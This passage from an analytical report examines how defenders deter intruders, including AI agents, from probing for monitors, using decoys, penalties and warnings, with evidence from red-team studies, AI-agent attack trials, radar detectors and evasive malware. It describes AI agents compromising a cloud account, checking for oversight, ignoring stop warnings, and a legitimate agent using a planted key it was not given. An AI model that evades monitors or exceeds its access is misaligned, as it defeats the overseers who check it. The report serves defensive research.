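A detected probe is weak evidence on its own, so the company could respond in steps. It might first look more closely at the agent, then briefly suspend its access, and impose the full penalty only if it finds more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because, when intruders are rare, acting on every signal causes too many false alarms, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

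Suppose the company reviews all 260 detected agents in the first example, and each agent loses 1 in time and worry during its review. The reviews correctly identify 90 percent of the guilty agents and wrongly find 1 percent of the innocent ones guilty. The company then penalizes 54 guilty agents and 2 innocent ones. With a penalty of 40, innocent agents lose about 280 in total, compared with about 8,000 if the company penalizes everyone it detects.

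A milder response deters less. In the earlier example, decoys caught 20 percent of perfect probes, and a penalty of 40 left the agent with an expected payoff of −2. Adding the review raises the payoff to −1.4, which still deters the agent. But a review of a probe may find little, because the agent has not copied anything yet. If the review confirms only half of the guilty agents, the payoff rises to +1.8 and the agent probes. The company would then have to raise the penalty above 58. A penalty that high is easier to justify after a review, because fewer innocent agents would receive it.

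A suspension without any later penalty deters much less. If the agent loses 5 from the suspension and is kept out for the day, the decoys would have to catch about 55 percent of perfect probes to deter it, compared with 13 percent when it also loses 40 in a later penalty. But the suspension stops the copying that day, and the company can apologize to an innocent employee and restore their access.

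The company could also divert the agent instead of suspending it. Sahin, Hebert and Santana de Oliveira (*Lessons Learned from SunDEW*) built a system that moves a suspicious visitor to a copy of the website filled with invented data. A legitimate security tester loses little, because any vulnerability in the copy also exists in the original. An ordinary customer could lose more, such as an order that never reaches the shop. Diversion protects the real data even if the visitor notices nothing, but it can deter only visitors who know it might happen.

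Little direct evidence exists on how severe the response has to be. Sahin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shabtai and others in which participants played bank employees and earned a 10 percent commission for approving loans properly or 20 percent for approving them improperly. Participants who knew that some loans were fake made improper approvals about as often as those who knew only that they might be caught. This may be because being caught cost them only a bonus, or because they couldn't tell the fake loans from real ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

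## Experiments with human intruders

An overseer must announce a penalty for probing if it is to deter anyone, but the announcement also reveals that decoys may be in use. Intruders could use that knowledge to avoid the decoys, or they could become too wary to get much done. Researchers have tested how this knowledge affects professional *red teamers*, whom organizations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

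### One team, four exercises

The research began with pilot exercises at the US National Security Agency. *Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade) used them to work out how to measure the effects of deception. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes four of these exercises, held about six months apart, in which a team of three red teamers attacked a working research network. They had to map the network and copy anything of interest, and they thought aloud as they worked.

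In the first exercise, the team did not know about the decoys. Decoys made up 19 percent of the machines on that part of the network but received 83 percent of the team's exploits, which are attempts to break in through a software flaw. When these failed, the team members blamed their typing or their tools.

Before the second exercise, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys and that these had fooled the team the first time. The team became more cautious but was no better at identifying or avoiding decoys. It stopped attacking the machines with the oldest version of Windows and attacked those with a newer version instead, although both real machines and decoys ran each version.

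For the third exercise, the researchers removed the decoys but told the team that decoys were present. The team spent much of its time looking for them, confidently labeled some real machines as decoys, and never concluded that there were none.

Finally, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The team still found the decoys harder to identify than it had expected, but it now knew what set off an alert. It avoided detection by going back to older, slower methods and sending no traffic of its own over the network.

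This last exercise is the clearest case in these experiments of intruders moving to quieter methods, but they did so because of technical knowledge, not a penalty. When the team knew only that decoys existed, it grew cautious but kept using methods that the decoys could detect. Ferguson-Walter counts the slower pace as a gain for defenders, who have more time to find the intruder, but they would have to do so without help from the decoys. The evidence is thin. The same three people took part each time, so some of the change may be due to practice, and no other team attacked the network for comparison.

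### The Tularosa study

The researchers then ran a much larger experiment. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes it as the largest of its kind on professional red teamers, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. The researchers analyzed data from 123 of the 139 participants, after excluding two sessions with technical or timing problems and one person who did not qualify.

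Each participant worked alone for a day on a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers also told about half the participants, "There may be deception on the network," so some faced decoys without a warning and others were warned when there were no decoys.

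The participants played a group of skilled hackers who had already entered the network. They had to collect as much useful information as they could "without compromising future network operations", a hint to avoid detection. The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic, and asked participants to report their progress in a chat program. The task had no single score.

| Outcome | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
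|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported (mean) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for the most common exploit against real machines (mean) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| All intrusion-detection alerts (mean) | 550 | 734 | 973 | 1,138 |

The last row comes from Ferguson-Walter's (2020) dissertation on the study, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, and covers slightly fewer people.

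The researchers usually assigned everyone in a session to the same condition. Anything specific to one session, such as a conversation over lunch, could therefore look like an effect of the decoys or the warning. The statistical tests assume that participants are independent, so they don't account for this.

### How decoys slowed the intruders

Participants who faced decoys made less progress. They reported fewer successful exploits and targeted an average of about 23 real machines each, compared with 32 for participants without decoys. They also sent 25 percent less data to real machines. These differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large less than 5 percent of the time. Six of the 60 participants with decoys copied valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 without, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

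Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. This may be the study's most useful result for a defender who wants early warning.

Part of the delay arose because the decoys doubled the number of machines on the network, which left participants less time for each real one even if they never thought about deception. Ferguson-Walter accepts this and regards it as part of how decoys work.

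The size of the effects is harder to judge than the direction. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report averages and significance tests but no standardized effect sizes, and they omit nonsignificant comparisons between pairs of groups. With so many measures, a few differences could be significant by chance. The count of reported exploits also depends on how the researchers classified the chat messages. An earlier analysis of these reports, in the dissertation, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = 0.076).

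### Warnings when decoys were present

Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned touched one sooner, after an average of 12 minutes rather than 21. They also set off about 40 percent more of the alerts that a single data packet could trigger, and about 30 percent more alerts for scanning several decoys in quick succession. But only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned participants. All of these differences were significant.

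Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that warned participants looked for the deception. One wrote of having "wasted a lot of time" searching for it. In this report's terms, the warning led to more probing, most of it easy to detect. Participants moved from logging in to scanning, which set off more alerts, so they were not substituting a less detectable method.

The dissertation suggests that login attempts fell because warned participants gave up on a machine once it looked suspicious, which would mean that the warning helped them avoid decoys. The later paper argues that they made too little progress to reach the stage of logging in, and other results favor this explanation. Warned participants misidentified 45 percent more machines than unwarned participants did, either by confusing real machines with decoys or by getting the operating system wrong. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found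 that only one participant correctly identified any decoys. This person had been warned and also took several real machines for decoys, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

From results like these, the researchers conclude that decoys may work better when intruders know about them. Some of their evidence is indirect because it compares warned participants who faced decoys with unwarned participants who did not. For example, 25 percent of the warned group tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 53 percent of the unwarned group. The decoys alone could explain that difference. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the paper reports p = 0.0034 for a test statistic that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.034.

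A later dissertation, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, analyzes the network traffic from the study. It also finds that decoys are more effective when intruders know about them, and suggests that the effect lasts. Because it uses the same participants, it is not an independent replication.

### Warnings when there were no decoys

The 28 participants who were warned of decoys but faced none provide the best test of the effect of belief alone. The only planned difference between them and the 35 control participants was one sentence in their instructions. If that sentence slowed them down, a defender could get some of the benefit of decoys without planting any.

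Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, although most of the averages lean toward an effect. Warned participants reported an average of 4.8 successful exploits, compared with 8.4 in the control group, and 14 percent of them copied valuable files, compared with 26 percent of the control group. In screen recordings, 25 percent of warned participants and 41 percent of the others received a success message for the most common exploit, but the two groups set off almost the same number of alerts for it.

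The groups were too small to settle the question, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of belief. For the success messages, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 39 percentage points to a rise of 7. With groups of this size, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a single sentence of instructions.

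The warning may also have done little to make participants believe they were being deceived. When the day ended, participants described whether they thought there had been deception, and raters scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report an average of 3.60 for participants who faced decoys and 2.19 for those who did not, a significant difference. Warned participants averaged 3.21 and unwarned participants 2.58, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.125). The decoys therefore did more to convince people of deception than the warning did, and the condition meant to isolate the effect of belief may have changed belief too little to reveal it.

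The wording probably contributed to this. Participants read only that there "may" be deception, not what kind or how much. Ferguson-Walter says that the researchers chose a vague statement because real intruders are often unsure too, but that it left room for too many interpretations. In the earlier numerical example, an intruder stays away only if it believes that more than a third of the machines are honeypots. A participant could believe the warning and still expect far fewer.

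Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to the simulated network. Real networks are full of mistakes and odd settings that a suspicious intruder can take for traps, as the three-person team did in its third exercise. The Tularosa network was tidy, so warned participants had little to be suspicious of, though a few became suspicious anyway. One complained that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails. The explanation is plausible, but the three-person team had also been fooled by real decoys before and received a much more definite warning, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

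The alert counts don't suggest that the warning made people stealthier. Warned participants without decoys set off more intrusion-detection alerts on average than the control group (734 compared with 550), though that difference may be due to chance. The warning may have delayed people slightly. The two warned groups took 175 minutes to aim a standard attack tool at their first real machine, compared with 129 minutes for unwarned participants, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.072).

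Even a clear delay would not have counted as deterrence. The participants were under contract to attack the network, so they had little reason to leave it alone. An intruder who can choose another target might react to the same warning by going elsewhere, but the study could not detect that.

### Nothing to lose by setting off an alert

No defender watched the Tularosa network, and participants faced no consequences no matter how many alerts they set off. In her dissertation, Ferguson-Walter explains that blocking people would have ended their participation and reduced the data, while human defenders would have responded differently to different participants. These are good reasons to design a decoy experiment this way, but as a result the study did not test a penalty for probing.

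The lack of consequences may also explain why warned participants hurried toward the decoys. They lost only time by looking for decoys, so they had no reason to look quietly. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that intruders facing real consequences would probably behave differently. Restored deterrence and substitution are both predictions about agents that expect to lose something if they are caught probing, so the Tularosa results cannot show which is right.

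### Games that charge for probing

Laboratory games make it easier to set a penalty for probing. Many use students as participants and reduce an attack to a few choices on a screen. Ferguson-Walter's dissertation mentions one such tool, HackIT, which Aggarwal and others used to study how the timing of deception affects attackers. Computer science students attacked honeypots more often than real machines, but too few took part for firm conclusions.

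*Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making* (Sayed, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of penalizing probes. In its game, an attacker sees four web servers, two real and two honeypots. The attacker can probe servers, and each probe returns "regular" or "honeypot". The attacker then attacks one server or withdraws. Attacking a real server earns 10 points, attacking a honeypot loses 10, and withdrawing earns nothing. The game lasts 30 rounds, and the probe answers are false in 15 of them, chosen at random.

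The game has three versions. In the first, probing carries no penalty. In the second, a player loses 5 points for probing a honeypot and earns 5 for probing a real server. In the third, the penalty starts at 5 points and rises by 5 with each honeypot probed, while probing a real server still earns 5. Players learn the results only at the end of each round, so they cannot use the points to decide which server to attack.

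Most of the figures in the paper come from simulated players. Sayed and colleagues used a *cognitive model*, a program meant to imitate human decisions. It chooses actions based on how similar choices turned out before. The model skipped probing 16 percent of the time when probing was free, 18 percent at the constant cost and 20 percent at the rising cost. It withdrew without attacking 20, 22 and 26 percent of the time under the same three conditions. They conclude that the cost of probing has little or no effect on either decision. They report no statistical tests, and they say the pattern appeared only after they raised one of the model's starting values.

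The human data come from an earlier experiment by Katakwar and colleagues, which the model was meant to reproduce. People probed about equally often under all three cost conditions, and none ever skipped probing. They also attacked at similar rates, although they withdrew somewhat more often as the cost rose. The comparison with the model is loose because people could probe as often as they liked, while the model could probe at most five times a round.

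Under the rules Sayed and colleagues describe, this result is poor evidence that penalties for probing don't work. Since half of the rounds have false answers, a server that appears real is as likely to be a honeypot as one that appears to be a honeypot. The probe is therefore useless, except for a small advantage to a player who knows how many rounds are false and keeps count. As one would expect, the model attacked honeypots about as often as real servers in every version. The experiment cannot show whether a penalty would make people give up useful information.

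The constant cost is not much of a penalty either. A player who probes a server at random is as likely to gain 5 points as to lose 5, and so loses nothing on average, just as when probing is free. Only the rising cost penalizes repeated probing. Five random probes in a round would lose 12.5 points on average, more than a player could win by attacking a real server. If people kept probing under these rules, they may have been curious, or may not have worked out that the answers were useless.

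Players in the game can also only pay for a probe or guess which servers are real, so they cannot switch to a quieter method. A better version would make the ordinary probe accurate and expensive, and add a less accurate one that is rarely penalized. That would show whether players who gave up the expensive probe withdrew or switched to the less accurate one and kept attacking.

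## Experiments with AI attackers

Researchers can run an AI attacker hundreds of times from the same starting point, which they can't do with professional red teamers. Several groups did so in 2026, mostly to see whether AI agents touch decoys. In a few trials, they also changed what the agents believed about decoys and counted how many attacks succeeded.

### Marking lines at no cost

In the study *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, gave AI models a test designed for people. They summarize the study in *Hacking the Hackers*. Each of 21 models saw 174 snapshots of what an intruder might find on a system, such as file listings and web server logs. Some lines were harmless, some showed a real weakness, and some were decoys. The models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps, as the security blogger hrbrmstr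 (2026) explains in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*.

The models took the bait 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 people in an earlier study. Rates for individual models ranged from 61 to 92 percent. The study's 10,962 decisions equal 21 × 174 × 3, so each model probably answered every question three times. Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one, but this can't explain such a large gap between models and people.

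The models also found 77.6 percent of the real weaknesses, while people found 44 percent. The models may have marked more lines, which could explain both results. A model that marks almost anything unusual will find more weaknesses and take more bait, even if it is no more gullible than a person. The share of harmless lines the models marked would help test this.

Prinos and colleagues most emphasize the "recognition–action gap". When a model wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a trap, it went on to attack 73.4 percent of the time and avoided the trap only 20 percent of the time. But only one of the three examples in their summary clearly shows a model attacking a line it suspected. In that example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the line might be a honeypot but was "worth probing". In another, Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as decoys and then attacked a third, which was also a decoy.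 If the 73.4 percent includes cases like this, it overstates how often models attacked something they had recognized as a trap.

Prinos and colleagues also report that recognizing traps did not predict avoiding them, with a rank correlation of 0.08 (p = 0.73). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion of 98 percent of traps and attacked 73 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion of 10 percent and attacked 68 percent. The p-value is consistent with a comparison across the 21 models, which would not show whether a given model is more likely to avoid the traps it suspects. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5.

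The test also gave models no reason to avoid a suspected decoy. An agent that gains 10 from a real target and loses 40 on a decoy should attack only if the chance of a decoy is below 20 percent. If it loses nothing on a decoy, it should attack even when it is 90 percent sure that the target is one. A model that marked a suspected decoy therefore behaved sensibly. The study measures how susceptible models are to bait and cannot show whether the threat of a penalty would deter them.

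The models also did not attack anything. They answered a single prompt, with no tools or memory, so they never had to choose how to spend limited time. This may explain another difference from people. People targeted a real weakness 22 percent less often when a decoy was nearby, but a nearby decoy had no statistically significant effect on the models. The models could mark both lines, while an agent working in a real system might have to choose between them.

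### Early warnings in a cloud account

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts, has let AI agents attack a live account on Amazon's cloud service. It has a large stake in the results and calls AI attackers an "existential threat" to a company like its own. Tracebit built the test account, used its own decoys, and chose where to put them.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes the account as it stood in July. It had about 300 resources, made to look like a company's working systems, and configuration mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. Each agent started with a low-privilege login and instructions to act as a red teamer and do as much as it could, stealthily where possible, without destroying anything.

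In the first trial, described in Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries*, ten models made 951 attack runs and took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. Of the runs that led to a compromise, 95.9 percent set off a canary token alert before the attack succeeded (Brucato 2026, *Webinar*). The median alert came 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action. The result seems to extend to at least one newer attack program, ARTEX. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched a canary token in all 59 of its runs, usually within five minutes.

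These are good results for detection, but an alert doesn't stop an attacker unless somebody acts on it. In a later Tracebit trial with ordinary canary tokens in place from the start, the attacker still reached at least one of its objectives in 70 of 71 runs. This comparison helps Tracebit sell its newer techniques, so the result isn't purely against the company's interest.

A decoy can also stop an agent without deterring it. In a follow-up trial of 152 runs, Tracebit planted a fake secret containing text that triggers an AI model's safety refusals. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, reports that the share of runs reaching administrator access fell from 57 to 5 percent. The share fell because the text made the model or its provider halt the work, not because the agents weighed the risk of being caught and decided against the attack. An agent running on a model without those refusals might carry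 on.

### Bait beside the path and bait on it

Agents are less likely to touch a decoy if they can reach their goal without it. In Ghifiardi's exploratory runs, a small model ignored every optional decoy because it had already found a genuine leaked key. In a third run, which had no decoys, the same model found the key but tried the wrong addresses until its time ran out. It did better with decoys than without them, but these were single runs and prove little.

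Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one as bait. In this controlled study, removing the leak stopped every theft, with or without the bait. The bait led the system to cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the model read the fake key but sent a different credential and then ran out of turns, so there was no clear sign that it had recognized the decoy.

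With no thefts among 20 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 16 percent. The decoy might therefore have further reduced theft, but the study was too small to detect this. The models were also small, with 4 billion parameters in the controlled study and 9.7 billion in the exploratory runs. A more capable model might have looked for another weakness once the leak was gone.

In further trials, Ghifiardi had groups of agents attack the service while a legitimate agent worked alongside them. One legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the planted key that seemed to have leaked there instead, and lost its access. A legitimate agent in another trial saw the planted key and left it alone. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but if half of all legitimate agents used the planted key, its use would only about double the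 odds that an agent was an attacker.

An employee with a working password has little reason to try one found in an old file, but an AI agent may try whatever seems likely to finish the task. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating an agent's use of bait as a strong signal but not as proof. His system suspends access for 15 minutes, which does limited harm if the agent is innocent.

### Telling agents about decoys

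The first Tracebit trial also included agents warned that deception might be present. Cox reports that the warning made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Full compromise, meaning administrator access plus a lasting foothold in the account, reportedly fell from 20 percent of runs to 3 percent.

This result is more direct evidence about deterrence than a count of touches, because it measures how much damage the agents did. The effect also looks stronger than any in the Tularosa study, where human intruders received a similar warning. However, the warning could have worked in several ways. Agents may have abandoned real resources that looked suspicious, or spent their time checking for traps. Some may have behaved more cautiously because they took the warning as a sign that they were in a test. An agent was deterred only if it held back because it expected to lose something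 by acting, and the only thing at stake for these agents was their instruction to be stealthy.

Cox sees little practical use in the warning, because defenders do not write the instructions that attackers give their agents. This is true of outside attackers, but a company that runs its own AI agents writes their instructions and could easily add a sentence about decoys. The trial does not show how such a sentence would affect an agent doing ordinary office work. It might prevent misconduct, or it might make an honest agent avoid files it needs.

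The result seems to conflict with Honeyquest, where models that voiced suspicion attacked anyway. According to hrbrmstr, the Honeyquest team acknowledges the conflict and wants further work on whether the environment, the prompts or the kinds of decoy explain it. The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. A warned agent could touch as many decoys as an unwarned one and still complete fewer attacks, for example because it spent time investigating them. An agent that avoids a suspicious resource in a cloud account may also miss a real one, whereas a suspicious model in Honeyquest could mark the line and move on.

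How well AI attackers judge decoys may depend heavily on how specific their information about deception is. *Rouxii* (2026) aims to measure whether a detailed briefing improves their judgment.

### A false report about real targets

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a larger test of whether beliefs about decoys can protect real targets. Seven models made 773 runs, each lasting up to two hours, in an account that already contained ordinary canary tokens. Tracebit added nine other kinds of deception, first one at a time and then all together, with roughly ten runs for each model in each condition. Most of the deceptions were meant to waste the agent's time, but one was a fake security test report that labeled real targets as canary tokens.

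The report cut the number of runs in which GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Tracebit says some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, although they could have exploited the targets.

This is the clearest evidence in these trials that a belief about decoys can lead an AI agent to leave real targets alone, but it doesn't clearly show deterrence. An agent might avoid a canary token because touching it raises an alarm, or because a fake target contains nothing worth taking. The second reason would apply even without penalties. Tracebit could test which reason applies with a report that described the same targets as real but closely monitored. Agents that were avoiding detection would still stay away, while those that were only avoiding worthless targets would attack.

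The agents may also have trusted a document too readily. A human attacker who found the same report might wonder why it was left in an account they could read. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, OpenAI's model Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. One possible reason is that Astra doubted the report and used it as a list of real targets.

Tracebit also left out of the count runs in which the model refused to continue, its provider blocked it, or something broke. Counting these as successful defenses could have exaggerated the results. But if the deception made refusals more common, the remaining runs would overrepresent the agents most willing to attack, and the true effect would be larger than the reported one.

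With all nine kinds of deception in place, success across the seven models fell from 70 of 71 runs to 13 of 70, though results differed widely between models.

| Model | Runs that reached an objective with all nine deceptions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 0 of 40 |
| GLM | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 |
| Astra | 8 of 10 |

An attacker who could choose among these seven models would choose Astra, and would succeed in about 80 percent of runs, compared with the average of 19 percent. Astra had only ten runs, so its true rate could be between about 49 and 94 percent, but even the bottom of that range is well above the average. An attacker with a weaker model could also try repeatedly. If each GLM run has a 20 percent chance of success and the runs are independent, five runs have a 67 percent chance of at least one success. To prevent repeated attempts, the defender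 would need to lock out the attacker, not just the individual agent, after the first alert.

The deception also lengthened Astra's average run from 9 to 81 minutes and raised the average bill for using the model from $5.55 to $21.77. The extra $16 would deter few thieves who wanted a company's customer records, but the extra 72 minutes could matter a great deal if a canary token had already raised an alert. Some of that time, however, may have come after Astra had reached an objective.

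### Agents that do not remember the last penalty

Most of these trials provide little evidence about how agents adapt to being caught. The Honeyquest models had no memory, and Ghifiardi began each session of his controlled study with a new conversation. An agent that cannot remember an earlier penalty cannot respond to it by giving up probing or switching to a method that is harder to detect.

In one of Ghifiardi's group trials, the system cut off three attacking agents between 39 and 59 seconds after it served them the bait. They kept sending requests, 58 in all, some of which reused the same fake key several minutes later. The penalty shut these agents out, but they showed no sign of learning from it within the session. They were running on a small model, and a more capable one might have worked out what had happened.

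AI attackers also adapt from one generation of models to the next. Tracebit finds more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in the training data of new models. Some decoys contain hidden instructions meant to derail the agent, but according to *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train models to resist them. Defenders are adapting too. The same paper describes AgentSnare, a system that chooses which fake files and services to add during an attack based on what the agent has done so far.

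A high touch rate therefore describes how particular models behaved before their developers or users had much reason to prepare them for decoys.

An experiment by the AI security lab Irregular comes closest to testing whether agents adapt. It ended a run whenever an agent touched a tripwire. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) reports that every model adapted once later agents could read a log of the terminated runs.

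### The missing experiment

To distinguish restored deterrence from substitution, researchers would have to let the same agents play repeatedly, penalize them for probing, and offer them a quieter way to find out whether they are monitored. They could reuse the customer-records example with the same payoffs and the monitor running on 40 percent of days. Every agent would have the loud probe, which is always right but which decoys catch 20 percent of the time. In some conditions, agents would also have the quiet probe, which is slightly less accurate but which decoys catch only 5 percent of the time. In one condition, they would have both probes and an ordinary clue that they can read without probing and that is right 80 percent of the time.

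An agent that calculated its expected payoff correctly would behave as follows.

| Condition | Days with a decoy alert | Days with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for probing | 20% | 60% |
| Penalty of 40, loud probe only | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty of 40, loud and quiet probes | 5% | 58% |
| Penalty of 100, loud and quiet probes | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty of 100, both probes and the clue | 0% | 56% |

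Alerts disappear in both conditions with a penalty of 100, but violations disappear in only one, so the experimenters would have to record every violation themselves, including those on days when the monitor was off. Contrary to these predictions, a real agent might keep using the loud probe out of habit, or stop violating as soon as it heard about the penalty, even if it had a reliable clue.

The penalty has to matter to the agent, and ending a run may not matter to one that has no stake in continuing. The experimenters could tell the agent to maximize its score and then deduct points, which would test whether it responds to incentives it has read about. Or they could train it with the score as its reward, which would test whether experience of being caught changes its behavior. In either case, they should first tell the agent that the monitor is always on. If it copies the records anyway,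 it is not responding to the penalty for the violation, and its response to a penalty for probing would be hard to interpret.

The agent would also need a memory, or at least a record, of earlier rounds, and enough rounds for a few penalties to occur. An agent that used the loud probe once a day would receive one penalty every five days on average. Over ten days, it would have about an 11 percent chance of receiving no penalty, so some agents would finish a short experiment without being caught.

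Experimenters can measure an AI agent's beliefs with less risk of changing its behavior than when they question a person. Asking a person whether the monitor is running may make them think about it. With an AI agent, experimenters can make a copy just before it decides, ask one copy the question, and let the other continue undisturbed.

Some agents should have honest work that takes them near the decoys. The number that touch a decoy would show how many innocent agents would be penalized, and the tasks they leave unfinished would show whether the penalty makes them too cautious to do their jobs.

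The experiment would need more runs per condition than Tracebit made. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 60 percent from one of 30 percent, researchers would need about 42 independent agents per condition for each model. Observations of the same agent on different days are not independent, because an agent that violates on Monday is more likely to violate on Tuesday. Testing seven models in five conditions would therefore take 1,470 agents, about one and a half times the number of runs in Tracebit's first trial.

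## Observations from speed enforcement, malicious software and AI agents in use

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like this, so the nearest evidence comes from drivers and programs that already look for monitors. Drivers have used radar detectors for decades, and many malicious programs check whether somebody is analyzing them. The record for AI agents is much shorter. In the best-documented incident, agents studied how a test would score them, which is different from checking whether anybody was watching.

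### Radar detectors and the devices that detect them

A radar detector is a radio receiver that warns a driver of nearby police radar. The driver can then slow down near radar and speed elsewhere, much like the agent that copies records only on unmonitored days. Virginia and Washington, D.C., ban detectors in all vehicles, a federal rule bans them in large commercial trucks, and most Canadian provinces ban them too.

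A radar detector only has to listen, but the usual design also leaks a faint radio signal of its own. Some police forces carry a device that picks up this leak. Where detectors are banned, this lets police identify and fine drivers who probe for speed monitoring, without searching cars to find the detectors.

Manufacturers responded by making detectors harder to find. Some models detected the police device and stopped emitting a signal, while others leaked a signal that the device did not cover. When police began using equipment with a wider range, manufacturers added shielding and advertised new models as undetectable.

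In Sanchirico's terms this is second-order avoidance, because the driver pays extra to hide the tool that helps to hide the speeding. It is also substitution, because the ban made leaky detectors risky and drivers who still wanted a warning could buy one that leaked less. Other drivers presumably gave up their detectors, but the history of the devices cannot show how many did or whether they then slowed down.

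Drivers can now also get warnings from phone apps. Some users report where they have seen police, and the rest read the reports. Only reading the reports is close to passive inference. The apps are also popular where detectors are legal, so detector bans cannot be the main reason for their success.

In 1993, Teed, Lund and Knoblauch reported that when researchers exposed highway traffic to police radar, many fast vehicles slowed down immediately, but most of the effect had disappeared about a mile later. This shows how drivers use radar detectors, but not what happens when police penalize them for having one.

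The evidence on crashes is weaker. Industry-funded surveys have reported fewer crashes per mile among detector owners, but they rely on self-reports. People who buy detectors may also drive more on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Comparing Virginia with its neighbors would not show whether detectors reduce crashes, because states also differ in their roads, speed limits and policing. A better study would measure speeds before and after police started looking for detectors, including on roads where they seldom use radar, but no such study seems to exist.

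Highway agencies have also used radar detectors to slow down the drivers who own them. They place unattended radar transmitters near roadworks, and drivers with detectors brake because they think police are nearby. The transmitter is a decoy that affects only drivers who are checking for real enforcement. Trials have generally found small reductions in average speed, as expected when most drivers have no detector. Drivers who use the road regularly may also learn to ignore the signal.

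Police can make radar detectors less useful without banning them. If an officer leaves the radar off until a car is close, the detector warns the driver too late to slow down. The driver learns very little from the detector's earlier silence, just as an agent learns little from a probe if the company decides again afterwards whether to monitor. Cameras that time a car between two distant points have a similar advantage, because slowing down at one of them does not help.

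### Malicious programs that check for analysis

Security companies often study a suspicious program by running it in a *virtual machine*, which is software that imitates a computer. Analysts may also attach a *debugger*, a tool for following a program step by step. Many malicious programs look for signs of either before doing anything harmful. If they find any, they may shut down or do something innocent so that they appear harmless to the analyst.

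In 2008, Chen and colleagues ran more than 6,000 malicious programs under different conditions to see how often such programs change their behavior when monitored. About 40 percent showed less malicious behavior with a debugger attached, but only about 4 percent did so in a virtual machine. These are imperfect counts of deliberate avoidance, because a program that does less may have failed to run properly. The software is also almost two decades old.

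Chen and colleagues suggested making ordinary computers look as if somebody were analyzing programs on them, so that malicious programs that check for analysis would not attack them. Like the unattended radar, this deters with false signs of a monitor. One such sign later became common without any deception, as companies moved much of their ordinary work onto virtual machines. Running on a virtual machine is therefore weaker evidence of a monitor than it once was, and a program that refused to run on any virtual machine would now miss many of its intended victims.

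Security products can also treat a program's attempt to detect analysis as evidence that it is malicious. In a 2022 study, Galloro and colleagues compared 45,375 malicious Windows programs from 2010 to 2019 with popular legitimate ones. Some techniques for detecting analysis appeared only in the malicious programs, but others appeared in both groups. Legitimate software may, for example, look for a debugger to prevent copying or cheating.

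The same study found that the prevalence of malicious programs using such techniques rose by only about 12 percent over the decade, while the techniques changed considerably. New checks seem to have replaced old ones, but better detection of the old checks may not be the cause, because Windows and the tools for analyzing programs also changed in those years.

Defenders can find evasive programs without detecting the check itself. In 2014, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel ran 110,005 malicious programs both on physical computers and in several analysis systems, compared their behavior, and identified 5,835 (about 5 percent) as evasive. This comparison resembles the oversight flip because it looks for a difference in behavior, however the program found out where it was running. It can therefore also reveal passive inference. But it fails if the program recognizes the physical computer as part of a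 test too.

Malware developers, rather than their programs, weigh the penalties, and they lose money when a security company identifies a program and blocks it. Malware therefore adapts mostly between one version and the next, as AI models do.

### A public honeypot for AI agents

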